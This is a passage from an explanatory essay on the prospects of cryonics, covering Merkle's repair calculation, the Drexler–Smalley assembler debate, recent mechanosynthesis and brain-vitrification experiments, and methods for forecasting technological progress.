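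Erasing one bit at room temperature must release about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, 30 times the energy Merkle allows per operation. His computer must therefore use reversible operations, which erase no bits, for nearly all its work. If engineers never manage that, the energy cost rises at least thirtyfold, to about $800 million at the old price, which a government could still afford.

These premises have very different standing:

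| Premise | Merkle's figure | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecules to repair | 1.2 × 10²¹ proteins, 2 × 10²³ lipids | Measured chemistry |
| Memory for the record | 10²⁵ bits | Physics; DNA already stores a bit in about 16 atoms |
| Minimum heat from erasing a bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | Physics |
| Weight of a repair machine | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ atomic mass units | A design on paper |
| Repair speed | 100 seconds per protein | Engineering hope, based on ribosomes |
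| Program to work out the healthy brain | 10³⁷ operations available | Engineering hope |
| Price of the energy | Under $10,000 | Economic hope |

Ribosomes are weaker evidence for the assumed speed of cryonic repair than they seem. They build new proteins in warm water from parts that drift toward them, whereas repair would require identifying damaged proteins and removing them from a frozen solid.

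Merkle concludes that present evidence gives no grounds for thinking cryonics is likely to fail, either because the information is lost or because nobody develops the repair technology. He also concludes that the damage from freezing is "likely to be reversible at some point in the future". His calculation supports the first conclusion much better than the second. The margins are so wide that the repair probably won't fail for lack of energy, memory or room for the machines. But wide margins wouldn't help if the machines couldn't perform the necessary reactions, or if there were no program for the 10³⁷ operations. Merkle's estimate of 85% or higher in *Will Cryonics Work?* assumes that the technology arrives more or less as expected.

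### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known criticism of assemblers came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", as quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a very small space, so an assembler would need several fingers to control them all. Smalley argued that these fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

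Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003. That December, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between him and Smalley, with an introduction by Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler called the fingers a straw man, because his assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms already hold each other in place. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

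Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes, but he wrote that enzymes work in water, so an assembler that relied on them could never make silicon, steel or anything else that water-based chemistry can't produce. He asked Drexler to explain the alternative if he had an equally precise dry chemistry in mind.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together, and side reactions would be rare because the wrong molecules would never come into contact. He said theory indicated that such steps could run a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's switching operations. Smalley still disagreed. He wrote that you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and that molecules pushed together by a robot arm will usually react in the wrong way. He thought only "a very, very short list" of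 reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley had refuted a machine that Drexler wasn't proposing. He also had a point about water. In a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Smalley's short list of reactions is a more serious objection, because the only way to settle it is to try the reactions and count how many work.

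Smalley conceded that water-based tools could make "the meat and bone of biology", which includes almost everything in a brain. This doesn't help Merkle's plan, because Merkle's machines must take apart tissue that is frozen solid, and enzymes can't work there.

Later critics included the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports Drexler's reply that they had misunderstood him, and that he does not claim a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. This makes his position easier to defend, but it also means that anyone who relies on assemblers for a particular job, such as brain repair, has to show that assemblers can do it.

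### What the 2006 review could determine

Both men were partisans. Drexler had asked for an independent review, and the National Research Council committee came closest to providing one. It found that molecular self-assembly, in which molecules form structures on their own, was feasible for making materials and simple devices. It also saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom, since experimenters had already placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon.

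The committee found assemblers harder to judge. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. It concluded that the range of reactions such systems could eventually perform, and their error rates, speed and efficiency, "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It added that someone can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to build it.

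Merkle's argument needs most of the quantities on that list. His margins can absorb a large error in speed, and brain repair may tolerate more mistakes than computer manufacturing does, since living cells routinely make them. Ribosomes, for example, insert the wrong amino acid about once in every 10,000 additions. The most serious gap is the range of possible reactions, because adding more machines won't help if no reaction can free a protein from frozen tissue without wrecking its surroundings.

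The committee advised funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. This was sensible because each reaction shown to work weakens the claim that only a few reactions can.

### What experimenters have built since

When Merkle wrote, the leading demonstration was a 1990 experiment at IBM, in which Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer arranged xenon atoms on nickel. They used a scanning tunneling microscope, which brings a sharp tip almost into contact with a surface. Xenon barely bonds to anything, so moving the atoms involved little chemistry.

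The first results close to what Drexler described came in 2025 and 2026. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual microscope arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. They stood specially designed molecules on a surface as tools and brought a flat silicon chip to them as the building site. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then used this method to build carbon structures in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Merkle is a co-author of both papers, and both teams worked at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa.

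Each tool in the 2026 experiment carried a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine cap. The team removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to create a reactive site and took off the cap. They lined the tool up with the site and set the voltage to zero so that no current could drive the reaction. Then they repeatedly moved the two surfaces together and apart, going 50 trillionths of a meter closer each time. Eventually the carbon bonded to the silicon. When the surfaces separated, the bond between the carbon and the tool broke, leaving the pair on the silicon.

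This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). The team also made an X out of nine carbon pairs, and added a second pair on top of an earlier one to form a chain of four atoms. Putting two of these chains side by side took four transfers in a row, the last of which succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts. The team did all of this at 4 K (−269 °C).

These experiments count against Smalley's view that precise chemistry needs a liquid, but they also give him some support. On silicon that the team had not prepared, the same tools produced a wide assortment of products, much as he predicted for molecules simply pushed together. Cowie and colleagues conclude that preparing the site matters as much as choosing the tool. More dry reactions are known to work now than in 2003, but there are still only a few.

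Merkle's repair machines remain very far away. *Mechanosynthesis*, on the website Biostasis, points out that four carbon atoms are "not a diamond lattice", and the proposed machines would need diamond-like parts. The error rate is also a problem. With a 93% success rate per step, 100 correct steps in a row would happen about once in 1,400 tries. A ribosome, which makes one error in 10,000 steps, completes a 400-unit protein without a mistake about 96% of the time. A factory would therefore have to detect and correct its errors, or make far fewer of them.

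A related Department of Energy project aims to make a perfect microscope tip by pulling off the defective atoms one at a time. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules to build materials. If such systems can run these slow experiments unattended, researchers could test candidate reactions much faster.

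### When experts say it can't be done

In his open letter, Drexler quoted Smalley's saying about scientists: "if they say it's impossible, they're probably wrong". It closely resembles a law that the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book that collects mistaken claims that something was impossible.

One of Clarke's main examples is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued in October 1903 that a practical flying machine was probably beyond human reach. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He also thought that a pilot who slowed down to land would fall. The Wright brothers flew that December. Newcomb's geometry was correct, but it doesn't show how large a flying machine can be. That depends on its speed, engine and materials, and Newcomb had no law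 of physics that limited those.

Clarke used the term "failure of nerve" for cases in which an expert has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton dismissed a flight to the Moon because a gram of nitroglycerine contains only about a tenth of the energy needed to lift a gram out of the earth's gravity. But a rocket doesn't have to carry all its fuel that far. It burns most of it early and leaves the exhaust behind, as Tsiolkovsky's equation had already shown.

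In a failure of imagination, by contrast, the expert reasons well but lacks a crucial fact that nobody has discovered yet. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of. Within 25 years chemists were identifying elements from the light they emit, and astronomers soon did the same for stars. Exploratory engineering can correct a failure of nerve by redoing the calculations with known facts, but it can't correct a failure of imagination. The undiscovered fact may also turn out to be an obstacle to a technology rather than a help.

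Defenders of cryonics like these stories, and Clarke himself estimated its chance of working as "at least 90%". But a list of wrong verdicts of impossibility proves little without a count of the correct ones. The Paris Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, and nobody has made one work in the 250 years since. Nobody publishes collections of correct verdicts like that one. If experts had called 1,000 inventions impossible, Clarke could have filled his book whether 50 of those verdicts were wrong or 900 were, so the book hardly helps us estimate how often such verdicts are wrong.

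A proper count would also have to group the verdicts by the reasons behind them. The Academy relied on a principle that experimenters have since tested in every branch of physics, while Newcomb reasoned from the materials and engines he knew about. Smalley's final argument is more like Newcomb's, because he named no law that assemblers would break and argued that working reactions would be hard to find. That is a reason to trust his verdict less than the Academy's, though he may still be right. Nobody has counted the machines that experts called possible but that never appeared, either.

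### Where physics stops helping

Physics is most decisive when a claim breaks a physical law. If somebody proposed to run Merkle's 10³⁷ operations on his energy budget of 10¹⁵ joules, using a room-temperature computer that erased a bit with each operation, we could reject the plan today because it would need about 30 times as much energy. Critics have found no comparable error in the general idea of repairing a frozen brain, so it has not been ruled out. Merkle's calculation adds some support by showing that energy and storage are unlikely to be the obstacles.

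Showing that a technology is physically possible gives almost no help in predicting when it will arrive. Merkle says that any time in the next few centuries would be soon enough, since patients in liquid nitrogen can wait. The National Research Council mentioned a figure of about 40 years for atomic-scale patterning in industry, but it got this by assuming that the smallest features on chips would keep halving every five years. It also warned that many unpredictable factors would decide what happened. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looked into the risks of atomically precise manufacturing, found little consensus on whether it was feasible, or on how and when it might be developed.

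We also cannot predict from physics what a technology will cost or whether anyone will want to pay for it. Merkle expects half a ton of repair machines to cost less than a few hundred dollars eventually, provided that the technology for making them exists, but no physical law sets that price. Astronauts last landed on the Moon in 1972, and nobody went back in the next fifty years, although the physics of getting there had not changed.

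## Laboratory tests of the steps that revival needs

Merkle's calculation assumes that a frozen brain still contains the information that repair machines would need. Biologists can test parts of that assumption by preserving brain tissue, rewarming it and examining what is left. A claim that depends on several steps fails if any essential step fails, so researchers can look for a failure now instead of waiting for the final outcome. A successful test is weaker evidence, because it rules out only one of the ways revival could fail.

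Revival involves roughly four steps, and for each of them researchers could get a result that would count against it:

| Step | How to test it | Result that would count against revival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure survives | Preserve a brain and trace its connections in randomly chosen samples | Brains that differed in life look identical once preserved, so nobody could tell which structure was there |
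| Function survives | Rewarm tissue and record its metabolism and electrical activity | Tissue that looks intact never works again, which suggests that preservation destroys something microscopes miss |
| What survives holds the memory | Train animals, preserve and revive them, then test what they remember | Revived animals behave and learn normally but have forgotten their training |
| Somebody can read or restart the memory | Ask people to work out from a preserved brain what the animal had learned | People with complete, detailed maps of many trained brains keep doing no better than chance |

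One failed protocol would refute very little because a better one might work, so these failures would have to persist as methods improved. Emulation also doesn't need working tissue, so it can skip the second step.

### Tracing the connections in a pig's brain

In 2010 the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered a prize for preserving a whole mammal brain. The winning method had to preserve the brain well enough that somebody could trace each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) back to the neurons it joins. It also had to keep the brain stable for at least 100 years.

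Aurelia Song, then at the cryobiology company 21st Century Medicine, used aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation to win the small-mammal prize with a rabbit in 2016 and later the large-mammal prize with a pig. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Song (2026) explains that neuroscientists could chemically fix a brain almost instantly but couldn't store it for a century, while cryonicists could store a brain but damaged it with cryoprotectants. Her method fixes the tissue first, which holds it in place while the cryoprotectant enters slowly.

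The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes how Hayworth examined the pig's brain. He watched the team remove the solid brain from storage at −135 °C, looked for ice damage as they cut it up, and took sections away. At a randomly chosen place in each of four sections, he used an ion beam to shave off thin layers and an electron microscope to photograph each new surface. The connections appeared traceable. The main flaw was abnormal clumps of lipids, which didn't seem to interfere with tracing.

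Together, these images cover roughly a billionth of a pig's brain, equal to a cube less than 50 micrometers wide. Random sampling makes them more informative than their small volume suggests, but four places are too few to rule out patchy damage. If a fifth of the brain had been badly preserved, all four would still have looked good about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Hayworth also saw no damage in the larger pieces and got similar images from several more regions, which makes patchy damage less likely.

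The prize was only for preserving structure, and the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* calls the product "a very, very dead brain". The Foundation doesn't support offering the method to patients, because a medical procedure needs more quality control than one successful demonstration provides.

### Vitrification without a fixative

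We can learn less from the prize about brains that technicians vitrify without fixing first. When they pump cryoprotectant through the blood vessels, water leaves the brain faster than the cryoprotectant can enter, and the brain may lose half its weight. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, people in the field take this shrinkage as a sign that the perfusion went well. But the shrinkage also squashes the neurons together so tightly that nobody has been able to trace them.

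Fahy and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*, tried to see the brain structure that the shrinkage obscured. They filled rabbit brains with M22, a solution that Alcor uses, and then washed part of it out before fixing the tissue for the microscope. At moderate dilutions, the brains expanded again and recognizable neurons and synapses reappeared. When the team diluted the M22 further, some neurons burst. Fahy's group says that a newer washout method prevents this but hasn't yet published the evidence.

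Fahy and colleagues conclude that vitrification alone preserves most of the brain's fine structure. Their pictures support this for many cells and synapses, and they found no ice damage. But they have not shown that anyone can trace the connections through randomly chosen samples, the test that the fixed pig brain passed.

### Restarting slices of mouse brain

The strongest evidence that function can survive vitrification comes from German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*. In the 1960s and 1970s, Isamu Suda and his colleagues had recorded some electrical activity from cat brains stored for years at −20 °C. *Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice* (2008) reports that in later experiments, vitrified slices of rat brain kept over 90% of their normal balance of potassium and sodium, a sign that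 the cell membranes still worked. But before the 2026 study, nobody had shown that synapses in adult mammal brain tissue could recover fully.

German told Nautilus that his team wanted to know how far brain function can recover "from complete shutdown". Molecules effectively stop moving in a glassy state at −150 °C, whereas they keep moving in a brain that has lost its electrical activity after being cooled for surgery.

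The team cut slices 350 micrometers thick from the brains of adult mice. Each slice included the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories. The researchers moved the slices through increasingly strong cryoprotectant solutions, up to 59%, and cooled them on a copper cylinder at about 130 °C per second. They kept the slices in the glassy state for ten minutes to seven days, rewarmed them at about 80 °C per second and washed out the cryoprotectants in steps. They could see which slices had vitrified, because those stayed glossy and transparent, whereas ice turned slices dull.

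The rewarmed slices used about 24% less oxygen at rest than untreated ones. Slices soaked in the chemicals but not cooled any further showed almost the same drop, so most of this damage came from the chemicals rather than the glassy state. Under the electron microscope, some mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) were swollen just after washing, but they looked normal within hours.

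Neurons in the slices fired again and received spontaneous signals from their neighbors at the normal rate. One type of neuron, in the CA1 region of the hippocampus, needed a stronger current to fire than before. Neurons in another region, the dentate gyrus, fired about as readily as usual.

The researchers also tested long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in a synapse's response after a burst of stimulation. Neuroscientists widely regard it as a basis of learning. The team sent two one-second bursts of 100 pulses per second into a slice and measured its response about an hour later, as a percentage of its response before the bursts.

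| Measurement | Untreated | Vitrified as slices | Vitrified as whole brains, then sliced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxygen use at rest (pmol per minute) | 173 | 131 | 138 |
| Response after the bursts, CA1 | 158% | 138% | Not reported |
| Response after the bursts, dentate gyrus | 125% | 148% | 125% |

In CA1 the difference between 158% and 138% was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but the team compared only seven slices with eight, too few to show that the vitrified synapses were as good as the untreated ones. A 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from roughly zero to 41 percentage points, and a loss of 41 points would be most of the normal increase. In the dentate gyrus, the vitrified slices strengthened significantly more than untreated ones, though this result came from only five slices. Synapses clearly remained able to strengthen after vitrification, but German's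 team hasn't shown that they work exactly as they did before.

The team also did not test whether old memories survived. A synapse that can strengthen after rewarming can still take part in new learning, but its earlier strength may have changed. Some other results are encouraging on this point. For instance, vitrified and untreated slices had a similar density of spines, the small bumps where neurons receive most of their signals. In a more direct test, researchers would strengthen some synapses before vitrification, leave others alone, and see whether the difference remained after rewarming.

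### From slices to a whole mouse brain

German and colleagues then tried to vitrify whole mouse brains inside the skull, after removing part of the bone. When they perfused the cryoprotectant in gradually increasing concentrations, the brains shrank to about 45% of their normal mass and no synapse responded afterwards. Alternating full-strength cryoprotectant with a solution that put some of the water back worked better, and left the brains at about 70% of normal mass.

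The researchers stored these brains at −140 °C for one to eight days, rewarmed them, flushed out the cryoprotectant and cut slices for testing. Only one in three attempts with this final protocol gave usable tissue. In those that worked, the dentate synapses strengthened as much as in untreated tissue, though their response to short bursts was much weaker. The researchers did not revive a mouse or record activity from a whole rewarmed brain.

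German and colleagues note that brain slices deteriorate naturally after 10 to 15 hours, so nobody knows whether the cells would have survived for weeks. They left out brains that had perfused badly or showed no detectable electrical activity, and acknowledge that the whole-brain results may therefore show the best case. They also warn against applying the results directly to large organs. They see limited implications for cryonics because the mice had not gone through the damage that happens around an ordinary death.

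Despite these limits, the results are substantial evidence that turning brain tissue into glass need not destroy its ability to work. They also raise a problem for current human practice, because the extreme shrinkage that some cryonicists regard as a good sign is close to what left the mouse brains unresponsive. German's team cautions against maximizing it. Fahy's rabbit results suggest that much of the structure may still be there, but that helps only with forms of revival that don't need the tissue to work.

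### Kidneys and the problem of size

Surgeons can test a vitrified kidney more completely than a brain, because they can transplant it and see whether it keeps an animal alive. *Winter is coming* (2021) describes a rabbit kidney that Gregory Fahy's team vitrified at −130 °C, rewarmed and transplanted. The recipient lived for 48 days. Fahy published the case in 2009, but in 2021 still nobody could consistently recover kidneys or hearts from temperatures below −45 °C.

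The main difficulty was rewarming. Ice can form during warming as well as cooling, and preventing it requires a faster rate during warming. Uneven warming, like uneven cooling, can also crack an organ. In *Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation*, Han, Rao and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems by heating rat kidneys from within. They filled the blood vessels with cryoprotectant and iron oxide nanoparticles, and later put the kidney in a coil whose alternating magnetic field made the particles give off heat.

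Eden and Dutkowski (2023), in *Prolonging Preservation or Assessment of Organ Quality*, report that Han's team stored kidneys for up to 100 days at −150 °C and rewarmed them at 78 °C per minute. The transplanted kidneys kept rats alive with no other kidney. *Scalable Purification of Iron Oxide Nanoparticles for Organ Cryopreservation and Transplantation* (2025) reports that the same group has since repeated this with nanoparticles purified by a scalable method.

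A human brain is a much harder target. It weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse brain, and the time heat takes to reach the middle of an object grows roughly with the square of the object's thickness. A brain 100 millimeters thick is nearly 300 times as thick as German's slices, so heat conducted from the surface would take about 80,000 times as long to reach the center.

German's team found that a stronger cryoprotectant solution (65%) prevented ice even when slices warmed slowly, but the solution also cut the slices' resting oxygen use to less than half of normal. Heating with nanoparticles may avoid this trade-off because it warms the whole volume at once. Engineers have been testing it on larger and larger containers of cryoprotectant, and *Physical vitrification and nanowarming at liter-scale CPA volumes* (2025) extends the work to volumes about as large as a human brain. These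 containers hold no tissue, so success would solve only the heating problem, and the cryoprotectant could still poison or shrink neurons.

### Worms that remembered a smell

Only an experiment with a trained animal can show directly that a memory survives. The best-known one used *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons, which researchers can vitrify and revive whole. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015), Vita-More and Barranco exposed young worms to benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds, for eight hours while the worms fed. The next day they vitrified the worms, kept them in liquid nitrogen for 30 minutes and revived nearly all of them.

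When the worms were adults, the researchers put them in the middle of a dish with benzaldehyde at one end. They scored each worm's position from −6 to 6, with 6 nearest the smell. Trained worms that had never been cooled averaged 4.23, and untrained ones averaged 1.34. Trained worms that had been vitrified averaged 0.72 points below the uncooled trained worms, a difference that was not statistically significant. Worms that had been frozen slowly also seemed to remember, although only about a fifth survived.

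This result refutes the general claim that no memory can survive vitrification, but it provides much less evidence about human memory. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by one of the original researchers, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the experiment and that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Alcor funded the work (Vita-More, 2015, *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals*), which makes independent replication more valuable.

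Vita-More and Barranco also say they can't tell whether the worms' memory depended on changes to synapses or on a more fragile chemical state. They mention evidence that worms trained for more than four generations pass the preference on to their young. An inherited preference can't depend only on synapses, since the egg has none. Other worm memories may be closer to human ones. *Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses* describes worms that learned to ignore a different smell, and links that memory to changes at their synapses. Vitrifying those worms would be a better test of whether memories stored in synapses survive.

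Researchers could also test animals with larger nervous systems. Vita-More suggests the Alaskan wood frog, which freezes in winter and thaws in spring. If a frog forgot its training after thawing, that would not show that vitrification destroys memory, because natural freezing is a different process. It would be more worrying if mice eventually woke from vitrification in good health and could learn new tasks, but remembered nothing from before. That would suggest that preservation destroys something memory depends on, even when the rest of the brain still works.

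### Reading a memory from a map

Reviving a trained animal would bring back its memories without anyone having to understand how the brain stores them. To emulate a brain, however, researchers would have to measure the right features of an inactive brain and work out what they do. In principle, they can test their ability to do this without reviving anything.

Nobody has yet published a convincing demonstration of decoding memories from a static brain. In 2024 McKenzie and colleagues wrote that doubts about which structures matter would remain at least until researchers could "reproducibly decode memories from static brains". At the 2025 Society for Neuroscience conference, a panel discussed whether and how anyone could decode a "nontrivial" memory from a connectome, the map of a brain's synaptic connections. Middlebrooks moderated the panel, which included scientists from Google Research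 and the Allen Institute (*Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, 2025). The question was still open even for brains that had never been vitrified.

A fair test could be simple to score. Experimenters would train each of 20 animals to prefer one of two smells, chosen by coin toss, and then preserve and map their brains. Other researchers, who didn't know how each animal was trained, would then say which smell it had learned to prefer. Someone guessing would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 tries. Success would show that the preserved structure held at least this memory and that people could find it there.

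An early failure would be hard to interpret, because researchers might not yet know how brains store smells. But if they could read the memory from brains fixed immediately and not from brains vitrified by the usual method, the problem would probably be vitrification. A failure to read memories from a wiring diagram alone might only mean that the diagram left out molecules such as ion channels and receptors, which McKenzie and colleagues think very likely matter too.

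Nobody can yet do the same for a person. The Brain Preservation Foundation estimates that a human brain has 150 trillion synapses, and Song says that imaging even one whole brain at the necessary resolution is well beyond present capabilities. Most of what people would want to recover is also more complicated than a preference between two smells.

### People preserved after they die

Nearly all these experiments used healthy animals, and the researchers chose when to preserve them. Cryonics patients are usually old or ill, and their preservation may not begin until after legal death. A critic can therefore accept every animal result and still think the people in storage have lost the information. This is a serious objection, and some of the best evidence for it comes from people who work on preservation.

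Song's prize-winning method has to start while the animal is alive under anesthesia. She founded the company Nectome and spent years adapting the method to start soon after death. From experiments on rats, her team concluded that perfusion has to start within about 12 minutes of the heart stopping. The team then tried the procedure on pigs. *Huge leap for brain preservation*, a New Scientist report, describes cell damage when the delay was 18 minutes and good preservation when it was just under 14. Future Timeline (2026) notes that the pig study had not yet been peer reviewed.

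This timetable fits a planned death, in which a terminally ill person takes life-ending medication with a surgical team waiting, but not most other deaths. Song also preserved the brain of a 46-year-old man who had died of ALS and donated his body to research, starting about 90 minutes after his death. She believes it is the best-preserved whole human brain in the world, but Hayworth looked at the images and didn't think the connections were traceable, and the solution never reached some regions. Song sells preservation that begins within minutes, so she has a commercial reason to stress the harm of delay, but she also had good reason to want this brain to turn out well.

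Fahy's study also included a human case. Stephen Coles, a scientist with terminal cancer, had allowed researchers to take samples from his brain and test how well it was preserved. He was short of oxygen for two days before he died in December 2014, and perfusion began about three hours after his death. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Gregory Fahy on major evidence for human cryopreservation* quotes a colleague who recalls that nobody knew what the samples would show and that a bad result would have been discouraging. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples showed no ice damage, and when Fahy's team partly rehydrated them, the cells regained their usual shapes.

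That result is better than many critics would have predicted, but it doesn't contradict Song's. The team examined the rehydrated human tissue only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the connections are traceable. The electron microscope images came from tissue that was still shrunken. A sample also can't show how well the solution reached the rest of the brain.

Some tissue does seem to last longer than twelve minutes. In *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* (2025), researchers could follow some connections in a dog's cortex preserved 1.5 hours after death, and in one human sample, though they had too little tissue to measure how often this worked. A Yale team restored some functions in the brains of 32 pigs by pumping a blood substitute through them four hours after slaughter, according to The Transmitter's *‘Zombie’ pig brains fire hours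 after death*. But restored function doesn't show that connections survived, since a brain could keep many working cells while losing the connections that hold its memories.

When blocked blood vessels prevent technicians from pumping chemicals through the brain, they can soak it in them instead, but this is very slow. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) studied brains that had already been fixed in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*. The preprint of that study, *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, reports that cryoprotectant took about ten months to spread evenly through a whole human brain, and that ice damaged the tissue if they froze it too soon. Fixative also has to soak in, and the deepest parts of the brain keep decaying until it reaches them.

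Supporters can fairly reply that researchers can measure the effect of delay. They could preserve animals 5, 15, 60 and 240 minutes after death and count the connections they can trace in randomly chosen samples at each delay. They could also test the common defense that future technology will recover what looks lost. For example, they could photograph fluorescent neurons in living tissue, let the tissue decay for a known time, and test whether a program can reconstruct the original from the remains. If the program failed at every delay beyond an hour, even as imaging improved, that would count heavily against reviving people preserved more than an hour after death.

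It would count much less against people preserved within minutes. Supporters sometimes defend all of cryonics with results that apply only to these best cases, and critics sometimes dismiss all of it because of the worst ones. McKenzie and colleagues add that strokes and dementia may destroy part of what makes up a person before preservation begins, in which case even a perfect method would preserve a damaged brain. A useful estimate therefore has to be for a particular patient and should account for how they died, how long they waited before preservation and which method the technicians used.

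## Extending trend curves, and how growth and error compound

Laboratory results show which steps work now, but not when the next one will. To predict when a technology will arrive, forecasters often measure how fast it has been improving and assume that rate will continue. Researchers have tested this method on dozens of technologies, so we know roughly how large its errors tend to be.

### Four kinds of curve

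Anything that grows by a fixed percentage each year grows exponentially:

value after t years = starting value × (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly rate, so 7% means r = 0.07. A small difference in the rate hardly matters at first but matters a great deal later:

| Yearly rate | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.6-fold | 11-fold | 131-fold |
| 7% | 2.0-fold | 29-fold | 868-fold |

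A forecaster who assumes 7% annual growth when the true rate is 5% will be about 21% too high after ten years and 6.6 times too high after a century. Improvement rates differ by much more than this between real technologies. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites measured rates from 3.1% to 65% a year. Over a decade, the slowest of these technologies would improve 1.4-fold and the fastest 150-fold.

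The best-known exponential trend is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, and the usual version gives a doubling every two years. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost now × e^(−mt)

where e is about 2.718 and m is the rate of decline. If m is 0.10, the cost halves about every seven years.

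Wright's law makes cost depend on experience instead of time. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936, for airplanes:

cost = B × (total number ever made)^(−w)

B and w are constants for each technology. Every doubling of the total multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is one third, each doubling cuts the cost by about 21%.

The two laws are hard to tell apart. If total production also grows exponentially, at a rate g, both give the same forecasts, with w = m/g. Their forecasts differ when that growth rate changes. If every factory closed, costs would keep falling under Moore's law but stop falling under Wright's.

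An S-curve starts out like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling, L. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of these methods, treats it as one of the main growth curves. A common version is

performance = L / (1 + a × e^(−bt))

where a and b set the curve's position and steepness. The trouble is that early data say almost nothing about L. Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and grow at nearly the same pace, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. When unlimited growth would have reached 10, the first is at 9.2 and the second at 10.0, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. When unlimited growth would have reached 1,000, the first is at 91 and the second at 909.

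### Forecasting the past

Researchers can test these laws by hindcasting, which means fitting a curve using only the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws this way on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence that a curve will predict the future.

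Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

Their method drew a trend line through all the past data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest cost instead and treated its path as a random walk with drift. In this model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks don't cancel out, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. Farmer and Lafond state the expected error as

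Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the forecast horizon in years, and m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. Ξ is the average squared error in the logarithm of the cost, in units of K², where K is the typical size of a yearly shock.

The first term in the last bracket, τ, comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows faster. The terms are equal when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the true drift.

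Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because good and bad years tended to come in runs. After they corrected for this, the model matched the errors well.

For solar panels, they had 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The price in 2013 was 82 cents per watt. Putting these numbers into the corrected formula gives:

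| | 10 years ahead (2023) | 50 years ahead (2063) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central forecast, per watt | 30 cents | About half a cent |
| One standard deviation either way | A factor of 2 | A factor of 10 |
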